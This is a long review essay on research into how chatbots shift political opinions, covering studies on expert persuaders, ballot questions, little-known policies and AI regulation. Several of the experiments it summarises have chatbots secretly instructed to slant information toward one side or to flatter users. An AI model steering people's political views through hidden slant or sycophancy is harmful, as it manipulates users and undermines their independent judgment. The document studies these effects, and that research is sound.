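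The results varied widely between studies, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76 per cent of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. They grouped the studies into politics, health and other subjects, and found that subject alone made no significant difference. When they also accounted for the AI model and for whether people had a conversation or read one message, AI did worse relative to humans on politics than on health, by 0.22 standard deviations.

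They rightly advise considerable caution about that last result, because the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results. Even if it were right, we could learn little from it about unfamiliar issues, because the review did not record how familiar the topics were or how sure people had been of their views beforehand. A topic classed as "politics" could be an obscure tax bill or a familiar issue such as abortion.

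A much larger experiment, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. More than 42,000 adults in the UK talked with 19 models about 707 political issues, and many took part more than once. This is the AISI study that linked persuasion to the number of checkable claims.

The researchers took the first ten issues from YouGov opinion polls, choosing ones with moderate public support so that opinion had room to move in either direction. For the other 697, they collected topics from YouGov's website and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to remove unsuitable ones. They also listed 15 main areas of British politics. GPT-4o divided each area into six subjects and wrote four positions on each subject, two leaning left and two leaning right. The researchers then removed positions that were unclear or irrelevant.

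The resulting list includes hospital waiting times, immigration and the regulation of AI, so it covers both old debates and newer ones. Participants rated their assigned position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group talked with an AI about uncontroversial topics, such as cats or iPhones. On average, persuasive conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

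Most of the first ten positions mentioned a drawback. For instance, one was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 "even if" food, fuel and housing cost more. Someone who had never thought about net zero would therefore have at least one reason on each side before the AI began. Under Zaller and Feldman's averaging rule, the AI's first argument would count for less.

Hackenburg and colleagues use their long list of issues to argue that the results apply to politics in general. The list suits that purpose, but an average over 707 issues doesn't show which issues opinions moved most on. Most issues also had too few participants to be studied individually. The control groups in the second and third experiments had 2,467 people for 697 issues, or between three and four per issue. Researchers could still group the issues, for example to compare familiar ones with obscure ones,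 if they first measured how familiar each was.

The study did measure something close to prior certainty. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were in their view and how important the issue was to them. The researchers gave these ratings to some of the models to tailor their arguments, and also considered them when choosing persuasive conversations to train models on. But the main analyses are about the models, the instructions and the accuracy of the claims, and don't show whether less confident people changed their minds more. Comparing unconfident and confident people on the same issues, each with a control group, would provide much better evidence than anything in Anthropic's test.

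### AI against expert persuaders

Claude 3 Opus was roughly as persuasive as ordinary people who had written a short argument for a possible bonus. More recent models are much more persuasive. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

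The human persuaders included the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to use, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

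| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points out of 100 | How much more the AI moved opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI outperformed every group. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments, the best human was 4 points behind the AI.

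Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

More information may not always help, though. Chen and colleagues told half of their chatbots to persuade with facts and evidence, using an instruction copied from the 707-issue study. The instruction made the Claude model slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13.

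The ten issues in the contest with experts included the monarchy, immigration and assisted suicide, which most British adults would already have heard of. The AI's advantage ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points and was statistically significant on all ten issues. So AI can change opinions on familiar issues, and can do so better than an expert. This weakens one of the original reasons for testing on emerging issues, which was that people might not change their opinions enough on familiar ones.

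Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much people knew about the issue beforehand. The AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among those who knew more (the 75th percentile). The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. It is the best evidence in these studies that AI's advantage over humans is larger among less informed people.

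It still doesn't show that less informed people moved further. Zaller and Feldman's averaging rule shows how one can happen without the other. Suppose a debater makes five points in favour of a policy and an AI makes 37, and the listener accepts all of them. As before, reasons in favour count as +1 and reasons against as −1.

| Considerations in mind beforehand | Average after five points | Average after 37 points | AI's advantage |
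|---|---|---|---|
| Two (one on each side) | +0.71 | +0.95 | 0.23 |
| Twenty (ten on each side) | +0.20 | +0.65 | 0.45 |

The person with two considerations shifts more in both conversations, but the AI's advantage is larger with the person who has twenty. Five points are enough to cause most of the shift in someone who has hardly thought about the issue, so the other 32 add little.

In fact, the AI's advantage was larger among people who knew less. One possible reason is Zaller's point that well-informed people reject arguments that clash with their politics, so many of the AI's extra arguments would have no effect on them. Starting opinions could also explain some of the difference, if people who knew less tended to begin with lower support for the position. The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low support and 3.7 among those who began with high support,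 perhaps because people who already agreed had less room to move.

The last of the four experiments measured behavior. After talking with an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 6 pence, and the AI increased it by about 17 pence.

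This is some evidence that AI changes more than people's survey answers. But Save the Children is a well-known charity, and a pound is very little to give up. People also chose straight after the conversation, before its effect had time to fade.

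## Little-known policies: what people concluded after asking a slanted chatbot

In the contest with elite debaters, the AI had instructions to persuade, but people who ask a chatbot about politics usually just want information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that up to 13 per cent of eligible British voters may have used a chatbot to look up something relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election. In an experiment in the same paper, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who used a search engine. But people can learn accurate facts and still form a lopsided view if most of those facts favour one side.

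### Four policies that few people knew

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats learn about two obscure policies by talking with a chatbot. One was a policy conservatives tend to support, either covenant marriage, which requires counselling beforehand and limits the grounds for divorce, or unilateralism, in which a country acts abroad without considering other countries' interests or support. The other was a policy liberals tend to support, either multifamily zoning, which sets aside areas for buildings with several homes, or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants.

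Participants rated their knowledge of each policy and their support for it, sent the chatbot 3 to 20 messages, and then answered the same questions again. They could write whatever they liked, and about 81 per cent began with some version of "What is covenant marriage?" Only about 6 per cent asked for the chatbot's opinion. These conversations resemble the woman asking about AI companions much more than a debate does.

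All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fisher and colleagues attached a hidden instruction to every message for the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican", a "radical left US Democrat" or a neutral citizen. The two partisan instructions also specified whether to support or oppose the policy. They banned the first person and words like "conservative" or "liberal", so the slanted answers were presented as information about the policy rather than somebody's opinion.

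One Republican who initially agreed with multifamily zoning asked the conservative chatbot what it meant. The chatbot gave a definition and added that such laws often restrict single-family homes. The participant thought the policy would help people who can't afford to buy. The chatbot accepted this, but then listed unnamed opponents' concerns about overcrowding, traffic and lower property values. When the participant suggested that expensive buildings might cause few problems, the chatbot returned to traffic and neighbourhood character. The participant replied that it had made "some great points" and ended up strongly disagreeing with the policy. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, this person had one or two considerations in favour, and the chatbot supplied more against.

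The table shows how the slanted chatbots changed support compared with the neutral one. Negative numbers mean people became less favourable to the policy. The numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, which models the odds of larger or smaller changes of opinion. A coefficient of −1.44 means the odds of a less favourable change were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot (e^1.44 ≈ 4.2). Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

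| Participants and policies | Chatbot against: everyone | Chatbot against: no prior knowledge | Chatbot in favour: everyone | Chatbot in favour: no prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative policies | −0.85* | −0.97* | +0.98* | +0.89* |
| Republicans, conservative policies | −0.79* | −0.88 | +0.19 | −0.18 |
| Democrats, liberal policies | −1.44* | −1.70* | −0.01 | +0.58 |
| Republicans, liberal policies | −1.42* | −1.34* | −0.20 | +0.64 |

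Among all participants, a chatbot that opposed a policy lowered support for it in every row of the table, even when its slant clashed with the person's party, while one that favoured a policy raised support in only one row. Unfavourable messages also had larger effects than favourable ones on the voters in Cook County.

Fisher and colleagues think the favourable chatbots often had little room to raise support, because Republicans already liked the conservative policies and the neutral chatbot raised support for the liberal ones in both parties. They suggest that a conservative who learns about the Lacey Act may like its criminal penalties, since no party leader has signalled that conservatives should oppose it. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the neutral one leaned towards the liberal policies or whether people like those policies once they know what they are.

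Between 53 and 75 per cent of participants, depending on their party and the type of policy, had no prior knowledge of the policy they discussed. If weak opinions are easier to change, the slant should have had a larger effect on these people. Of the five significant effects in the full sample, three were slightly larger among people with no prior knowledge and two were slightly smaller. This is a poor test, though, because these people make up most of the full sample. Comparing them directly with the better-informed participants would have been more useful.

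The questionnaire may also have recorded some guesses as opinions. Before the conversation, participants could answer "I don't know enough to say", but afterwards they had to agree or disagree. The comparison between chatbots remains fair because people who used the neutral one faced the same choice. But some participants may still have had no opinion after the conversation, and the slant may only have influenced their guesses.

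### Dividing a city's money

The same participants also played a mayor with leftover money to divide among public safety, veterans' services, schools and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and made a final decision. In this task, 48 per cent asked the chatbot for its opinion.

Democrats who used the conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget from schools and 2.7 from welfare. They added 5.5 points to veterans' services and 3.0 to public safety. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot added 5.0 points to schools and 3.4 to welfare, taking most of that from public safety. Both groups moved about $8 of every $100 towards the other party's priorities.

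A slanted chatbot can also influence decisions on familiar issues such as schools and policing, which Americans have argued about for decades. We can't tell whether the influence was weaker than on covenant marriage, because one task measured agreement and the other measured shares of a budget. People with strong views on schools may still care very little how an imaginary city spends its spare money.

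Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques and frames in the budget conversations. The three chatbots used broadly similar techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, although the difference between them was close to statistically significant (p = 0.07). They differed much more in what they emphasised. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative one said more about security and about health and safety, while the liberal one differed most in its use of fairness and economic frames.

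The researchers conclude that the slant appeared in how the chatbots framed the issues rather than in which persuasive techniques they used. That description seems right, but it doesn't show that the framing caused people to change their budgets. The hidden instructions told each chatbot which services to favour, and it is hard to argue for more police funding without mentioning safety. The analysis also left out the conversations about unfamiliar policies, where the effect of framing matters most to the argument about emerging issues.

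### Knowing about AI, and noticing the slant

Fisher and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI as a defence against slant, mainly because of one result. Among Democrats discussing the conservative policies, saying they knew more about AI than most people had a statistically significant coefficient of −0.79. The similar tests for Democrats on the liberal policies, and for Republicans on both sets of policies, showed no significant effect.

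Even the one positive result doesn't show that knowledge of AI protected anyone from the slant. The model included AI knowledge as a control variable, so the coefficient means that Democrats who claimed more knowledge moved in a more liberal direction on average, whichever chatbot they used. Testing for protection would require estimating the effect of slant separately for people who know more and less about AI. The groups were small for this, with only 49 Democrats claiming above-average knowledge.

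About 54 per cent of people who used a slanted chatbot suspected that it was biased, compared with roughly 15 per cent of those who used the neutral one. Noticing the bias made no significant difference to how opinions changed, but this test could also have missed a real effect. If noticing the bias made people resist it, users of the conservative chatbot would be more liberal than they otherwise would have been, users of the liberal chatbot would be more conservative, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

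Other evidence on this point conflicts. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports an experiment on more than 2,000 Americans in which the 8.6 per cent who recognised that search results were biased shifted further than everyone else. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), which studied belief in misconceptions, reports the opposite for chatbots. People who notice a slant may have seen a stronger version of it, which would make noticing look less protective than it is.

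### Slant and flattery on ranked-choice voting

The experiment on biased search results demonstrated the search engine manipulation effect, in which biased results shift the opinions of undecided people. The August 2026 paper *AI-Supported Information Seeking* tests whether something similar happens when people use AI to search for information about ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates by preference instead of choosing only one.

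The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plans in advance. They randomly varied whether the AI's information favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting and whether its tone was neutral or highly flattering. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less susceptible to both.

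Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found that what people learned from AI advice usually affected their decisions more than the AI's sycophancy did. In their experiment, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. AI advice generally moved them away from their initial leanings, though a more sycophantic AI did this less. On an emerging issue, a person may have no initial leaning for a chatbot to agree with. Flattery can then work only by making the person feel better about the chatbot or the conversation, so the slant of the information probably matters even more.

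The ranked-choice experiment bears more directly on the argument about emerging issues than most of the others. Americans have voted on ranked-choice voting in ballot questions, so an opinion about it can determine how someone votes. The result therefore matters in its own right, not just as a stand-in for results on abortion or immigration. The experiment also tests whether people who are new to an issue change their opinions more, as Anthropic assumed when it chose its 28 topics.

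The smaller effect on people who already knew about ranked-choice voting has at least two possible explanations. They may have held firmer opinions, as the argument predicts. Or they may have been no harder to influence, but had already heard the same arguments and changed their minds (pretreatment). The researchers also couldn't randomly assign past exposure, and people who know about voting systems probably follow politics more closely in general.

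The findings on trust are harder to explain. People who trusted AI more were less susceptible to the slanted information, but people were more susceptible if they believed more strongly in the "machine heuristic", roughly the idea that machines are more objective than humans. The measure of trust may partly reflect experience with AI. In the Chinese study of GM food, more experienced users also changed their attitudes less.

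### Two events that few people remember

In both experiments, the researchers chose which way the AI would lean. Fisher and colleagues also used extreme slants. On a standard political questionnaire, their neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions, the conservative one on 6 per cent and the liberal one on none. Companies are unlikely to release a general-purpose chatbot instructed to answer as a radical partisan, so the effects could be much smaller in ordinary use.

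*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) included a milder and more realistic condition. In the study, 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events. In the Seattle General Strike of 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, students campaigned for courses on the history and culture of students of colour.

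Participants read summaries either from Wikipedia or from a liberal, conservative or default version of GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher but didn't give it a political view. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

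| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The liberal version had a similar effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives, but the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written weaker conservative summaries because the instruction conflicted with its usual lean.

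The default result matters most here because nobody asked for a slant. GPT-4o's default summaries left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but the difference was very small, a tenth of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Without a group that read nothing, we can't tell how far either source moved opinion.

The researchers chose these events because few people know about them. In Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell says that well-known events like the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because many people already have strong views about them. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't include any well-known events.

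The events were obscure, but the researchers measured opinions on familiar issues such as strikes. People have argued about strikes for well over a century, and most adults probably had some view of them before reading about Seattle. The experiment is therefore evidence that an unfamiliar example can slightly change opinion on a familiar issue, more than it is a test of opinion on emerging issues. If so, a slant on little-known subjects could matter even if nobody ever votes on them.

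Karell also suggests that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but they might equally fade between uses. Fisher and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both measured opinions right after people had read the AI's text. In AISI's 707-issue study, most of the effect disappeared within a month.

### Comparisons with familiar issues

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested slanted chatbots on the defence budget, an issue that most Americans know. Its 336 participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after talking to a chatbot that subtly argued for more spending, subtly argued for less, or was neutral. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one arguing for more spending raised the preferred level by a statistically significant 0.43 points. The one arguing for less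 lowered it by 0.19 points, but this effect was not statistically significant.

Dividing a logistic coefficient by 1.81 turns it approximately into standard deviations, which allows a rough comparison between these results and those for the four obscure policies. On that scale, the eight effects on unfamiliar policies in the full sample average about 0.38 standard deviations in the direction of the slant, and the two effects on defence spending average about 0.28. The gap is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. It could also come from the instructions, since a chatbot told to be a "radical" partisan is likely to push harder than one told to steer people subtly.

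Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot that clashed with their values, but the evidence for it is thin. After talking with the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more defence spending than before, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral chatbot. Among liberals, 11 per cent moved towards lower spending after hearing the case for more, compared with 13 per cent after a neutral conversation. If backfire were common on familiar issues and rare on unfamiliar ones, it would be a good reason to worry more about unfamiliar issues.

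Comparing people who know more and less about the same issue avoids some of these problems. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, with 2,004 Americans and four health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and GM food. Everyone saw a mock page of 12 search results on one topic, split equally between benefits, harms and neutral facts. For most, the page also had a GPT-4o summary of about 100 words that drew only on those results but mentioned just the benefits or just the harms.

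The summaries added no new information, yet they shifted attitudes by nearly 0.4 points on a six-point scale in whichever direction they leaned. A summary of harms also changed attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. These results support the idea that an AI system can influence opinion just by choosing what to include and what to put first.

Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who were less familiar with the topic. Their effect on attitudes shrank by 0.19 points, about half its average size, with each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale. Summaries of harms changed attitudes by about the same amount however familiar people were. Their effect on what people intended to eat or drink was larger among those who knew the topic better, but this difference wasn't significant.

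In the most direct of these comparisons, people new to an issue were easier to persuade to support it, but no easier to persuade to oppose it. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity only after participants had seen the page, to avoid drawing attention to the topic beforehand. Reading a summary of the benefits of raw milk may have made participants feel more familiar with it, which could have distorted the comparison.

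## The Massachusetts vote on psychedelics

In November 2024, Massachusetts voted on whether to legalise some psychedelic drugs, which alter perception and mood. Question 4 would have allowed people aged 21 and over to grow, possess and use limited amounts of five substances found in mushrooms and plants, including psilocybin and mescaline. Licensed centres could also have supplied the drugs for supervised use, but shops could not have sold them. Voters rejected the proposal by about 57 per cent to 43.

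The issue was fairly new. Only Oregon and Colorado had passed similar state-wide measures, and the national parties had not taken opposing sides. But most people in Massachusetts probably had opinions about drugs in general, and the state had legalised cannabis through a ballot question eight years earlier. People who formed an opinion on Question 4 could vote on it within days, unlike those who formed one on covenant marriage.

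### A chatbot arguing for Yes or No

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 501 people in the week before the election. The researchers explained Question 4, asked each person for their position on a scale from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), and had them write their reasons. They gave the AI these reasons and instructed it to persuade the person to vote a particular way.

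People who began below 20, whom the researchers called strong opponents, talked with either an AI that argued for Yes or a control AI that argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters, who began above 80, talked with either an AI that argued for No or the control AI. Everyone in between talked with an AI that argued for either Yes or No, with no control group. The design avoids trying to persuade people who already agree and whose scores could change little, but the results for the three groups measure different things.

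| Starting position | Comparison | Effect on support for Question 4 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents (99 people) | AI for Yes against control | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Middle (193 people) | AI for Yes against AI for No | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters (209 people) | AI for No against control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The 22.7 points in the middle row are the gap between two groups that the AI pushed in opposite directions. The regression behind that number predicts that someone who began at 50 would finish at about 39 after the AI argued for No and 62 after it argued for Yes. That is a change of 11 or 12 points in either direction, so people in the middle did not clearly move further than strong opponents did.

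Changes in the middle of the scale are more likely to affect a vote, though. An undecided person could end up on either side depending on which AI they talked to, while the regression predicts that a strong opponent who began at 10 would reach only about 25 after hearing the case for Yes. Strong opponents also seem to have moved further than strong supporters, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Lin and colleagues removed a sentence speculating about it, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper.

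The conversations influenced some related opinions. In the middle group, the two AIs produced a gap of 8.9 points on legalising drugs in general and 5.3 on legalising synthetic drugs. They made no significant difference to opinions on cannabis in any group. People may have held firmer views on cannabis because it had been legal for years. But the AIs had no instructions to discuss it, so this is weak evidence that familiarity made people harder to persuade.

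An AI fact-checker gave the chatbots' claims a median accuracy score of 90 out of 100, with no significant difference between claims for Yes and claims for No. So mostly accurate claims on both sides led similar people to different positions on the same ballot question.

### Larger effects than in a presidential race

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates and rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. The table shows the gap between the two groups. The Canadian and Polish figures cover only participants who used the standard version of the chatbot, about half of those in Canada and a quarter of those in Poland.

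| Vote | Participants in the experiment | Gap between opposing AIs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Question 4, middle group only | 193 | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |

The last row exaggerates the contrast because it leaves out people with extreme positions, while the other rows include them. The gap on Question 4 would average about 14 points across all 501 people if an AI had no effect on strong supporters or opponents when it argued for the side they already favour. That is nearly five times the effect in the US presidential race but only 1.4 times the effect in Canada and Poland.

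The Canadian and Polish results make it hard to attribute the AI's larger effect on opinions about psychedelics to the newness of the issue. National elections are very familiar, yet the AI moved people more than three times as far in those two elections as in the American one. Most of the gap between the U.S. presidential race and Question 4 therefore also appears between that race and the Canadian and Polish elections. Part of the larger effect may still be because people had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

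Some of the foreign candidates were newer, so the explanation could still be partly right. Mark Carney, for example, had entered electoral politics only a few months before the Canadian election. Canadians may have had weaker opinions of him than Americans had of Trump, even though they knew the parties and the issues well. But Lin and colleagues did not measure the strength of people's opinions of the candidates in a way that would test this.

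The researchers suggest other reasons for the small American effect. Voters had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The US had a two-party contest, while Canada and Poland had several parties. The American chatbots also had a strange combination of goals with the other side's supporters, which were to make them like the candidate more and to discourage them from voting. Lin and colleagues dropped the second goal in Canada and Poland.

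### New information or weak opinions

An AI can have less effect on people who have already heard a lot about a candidate (pretreatment), even if their opinions are weak, because it has less to tell them. To test how much the AI relied on information, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots in Canada and Poland not to use facts or evidence. The gap between opposing AIs fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and to 2 in Poland. If the AI influenced people mostly by giving them facts they hadn't heard, we would expect it to have less influence in a race that Americans had followed for months.

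But besides facts, the instruction also banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" and other reason-based persuasion, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing". One of the resulting messages compared Carney to a ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener. The experiment therefore shows that people need some kind of substance to be persuaded, but it can't separate the effect of facts from that of arguments. Adding facts made little difference in the Cook County exit poll on nanotubes and GM food, where messages without facts still gave a reason.

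There are several other differences between the presidential race and Question 4:

- **A policy and a candidate.** Half of the Americans in the presidential experiment discussed a policy and half discussed a candidate's personal qualities. The gap between opposing AIs was about 4 points for policy and 2 for personality. Talking about policy helps, but the effect was still far below the one on Question 4.
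- **Party loyalty.** A Democrat who moves towards Trump moves against their party, but someone who changes their mind about psilocybin doesn't have to.
- **The scale.** The presidential scale made people choose between two candidates, and many began at 0 or 100. The ballot scale measured support for one proposal.
- **Advertising.** The presidential campaigns reached Americans with far more advertising than the campaigns for and against Question 4 did.
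- **The sample.** Strong supporters of Question 4 outnumbered strong opponents by two to one in the experiment, although the state's voters rejected it. The group of strong opponents was also small, so its effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

The wording of the instructions is a less likely explanation. The ballot chatbots were told to be "maximally persuasive", while the presidential ones were told to be subtle, respectful and fact-based. But in Poland, a chatbot without detailed advice on how to persuade was about as persuasive as one with it.

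Comparing only people with extreme positions makes the psychedelics result look less unusual. Among committed Trump supporters, the gap between the two presidential AIs was roughly 4 points. Strong supporters of Question 4 moved by 5.6 points after hearing the case against it, and the interval around that figure easily includes 4. Strong opponents moved much further, so not everyone with an extreme position on psychedelics held it firmly.

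### What Lin and colleagues didn't measure

The researchers would have needed to ask people how certain they were about Question 4, or how much it mattered to them, to test whether weak opinions moved more. They describe no such question in their methods for the ballot experiment. Dividing people by their position on the scale is a poor substitute because position shows how extreme an opinion is, not how firm. The same is true of the GPT-4 debates that Salvi and colleagues ran.

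A researcher could use the written reasons to count how many considerations each person mentioned, as Zaller and Feldman did, and check whether people who mentioned fewer changed their opinions more. Lin and colleagues have not made the conversations public, because developers could use them to train more persuasive models, but may share them with other researchers on request.

In exploratory analyses of the candidate experiments, the AI had less effect on people who were more involved in politics, which fits the idea that informed people are harder to persuade. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, the opposite of the result in the ranked-choice voting experiment.

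The ballot experiment also had no follow-up survey, so we can't tell whether anyone still held their new position on election day. A follow-up to the presidential experiment reached 84 per cent of participants an average of 41 days later, and the researchers estimate that about a third of the effect remained. They based this estimate on how well each person's change right after the conversation predicted their change at the follow-up, which is less direct than checking whether the two groups still differed. A person who had given a careless first answer might correct it in both later surveys, and the correction would look like lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues report simulations in support of their method.

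The experiment also does not show whether anybody voted differently. It measured opinion on a real ballot question, but the researchers sensibly told participants the experiment's purpose before the election to avoid affecting the result.

Ordinary conversations would probably have less influence than those in the experiment. Vargiu and Nai (2025), who refereed the study for *Nature*, note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that people outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot and will hear competing messages. It is less clear whether participants were on their guard. Nature Asia (2025) reported that they knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions in the presidential experiment described the AI as neutral.

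### A chatbot that only informs

Voters who know little about a ballot question may be easy to persuade, but they also have the most to learn. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot meant to inform people about three measures on California's November 2024 ballot. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let cities extend rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. None of these subjects is obscure, but only 57 per cent of participants said they knew about their assigned proposition.

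The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, answered questions using only the state's official voter guide. The 144-page guide includes an impartial analysis of each proposition and arguments from both sides. Ash and colleagues randomly gave 1,463 California voters either the chatbot or the relevant pages of the guide, and paid them 20 cents for each quiz question they answered correctly.

The chatbot made no difference on basic questions, whose answers appeared near the beginning of the guide. On questions that required more reading, it raised the share of correct answers from about 76 to 89 per cent. It cut the share of answers that people were highly certain about but got wrong from 25 to 11 per cent. People with the chatbot spent 80 per cent longer looking into a question of their own, and 12 per cent of them went on to look up another proposition, compared with 7 per cent of people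 with the guide.

These results show that a chatbot can help people find information, but they are weaker evidence that it helps people learn. Participants could use the chatbot while they took the quiz, and about a third of their messages to it were quiz questions they had copied and pasted. A week later, when participants could use neither source, the two groups scored about the same.

The minority who chose to use the chatbot again during that week did score 9 percentage points higher than other chatbot users, but this may be because they were more interested in the proposition. People who went back to the guide gave better reasons for how they planned to vote, while those who went back to the chatbot did not clearly do so. Reading a page of arguments may teach people something that looking up answers does not, but people were not randomly assigned to go back to the guide or the chatbot.

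Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people said they had voted. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to inform voters without steering them, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Chatbot users were 9 percentage points more likely than guide readers to report voting for Proposition 36, with a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to +21, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide most elections. Both groups had the same information, so the experiment can't show whether that information changed votes compared with reading nothing.

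### How many votes a slant would need to change

Even a large effect on the people who use a chatbot may not change a result if few people use one. If 13 per cent of Massachusetts voters (the upper estimate for British voters in 2024) had asked a chatbot about Question 4, more than half of those users would have had to switch from No to Yes for it to pass. California's minimum wage proposition lost by only 51 per cent to 49, so at the same rate of chatbot use, about one in ten users switching would have been enough.

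## AI policy: how settled public opinion is, and what framing does to it

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, which house AI systems. Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Results this lopsided are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI policy is still an emerging issue.

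AI is no longer obscure. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two national surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 76 per cent of Americans said in the summer that they had heard at least a moderate amount about it. But a person can hear about AI every day without ever thinking about who should pay when a model causes harm, whether developers should need a licence, or whether they should be free to release open weights (the files that let anyone download and run a model). Most Americans now want more regulation. Opinion on some of the specific questions looks less settled, and beliefs about the technology itself still change easily.

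### Beliefs about AI move more than opinions on regulating it

In May 2024, researchers tested two ways of framing AI on about 3,000 Americans. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group then answered questions, while the rest first read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described how AI would improve health care, jobs, policing and education, and the other described the harms it would cause in the same areas. The table shows how far each article moved answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the control group.

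| Question | Favourable article | Unfavourable article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on daily life be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | no significant change | +0.21 |

The unfavourable article had the larger effect on every question, as unfavourable messages did in Cook County. But it changed opinion on regulation less than a third as much as it changed support for developing AI.

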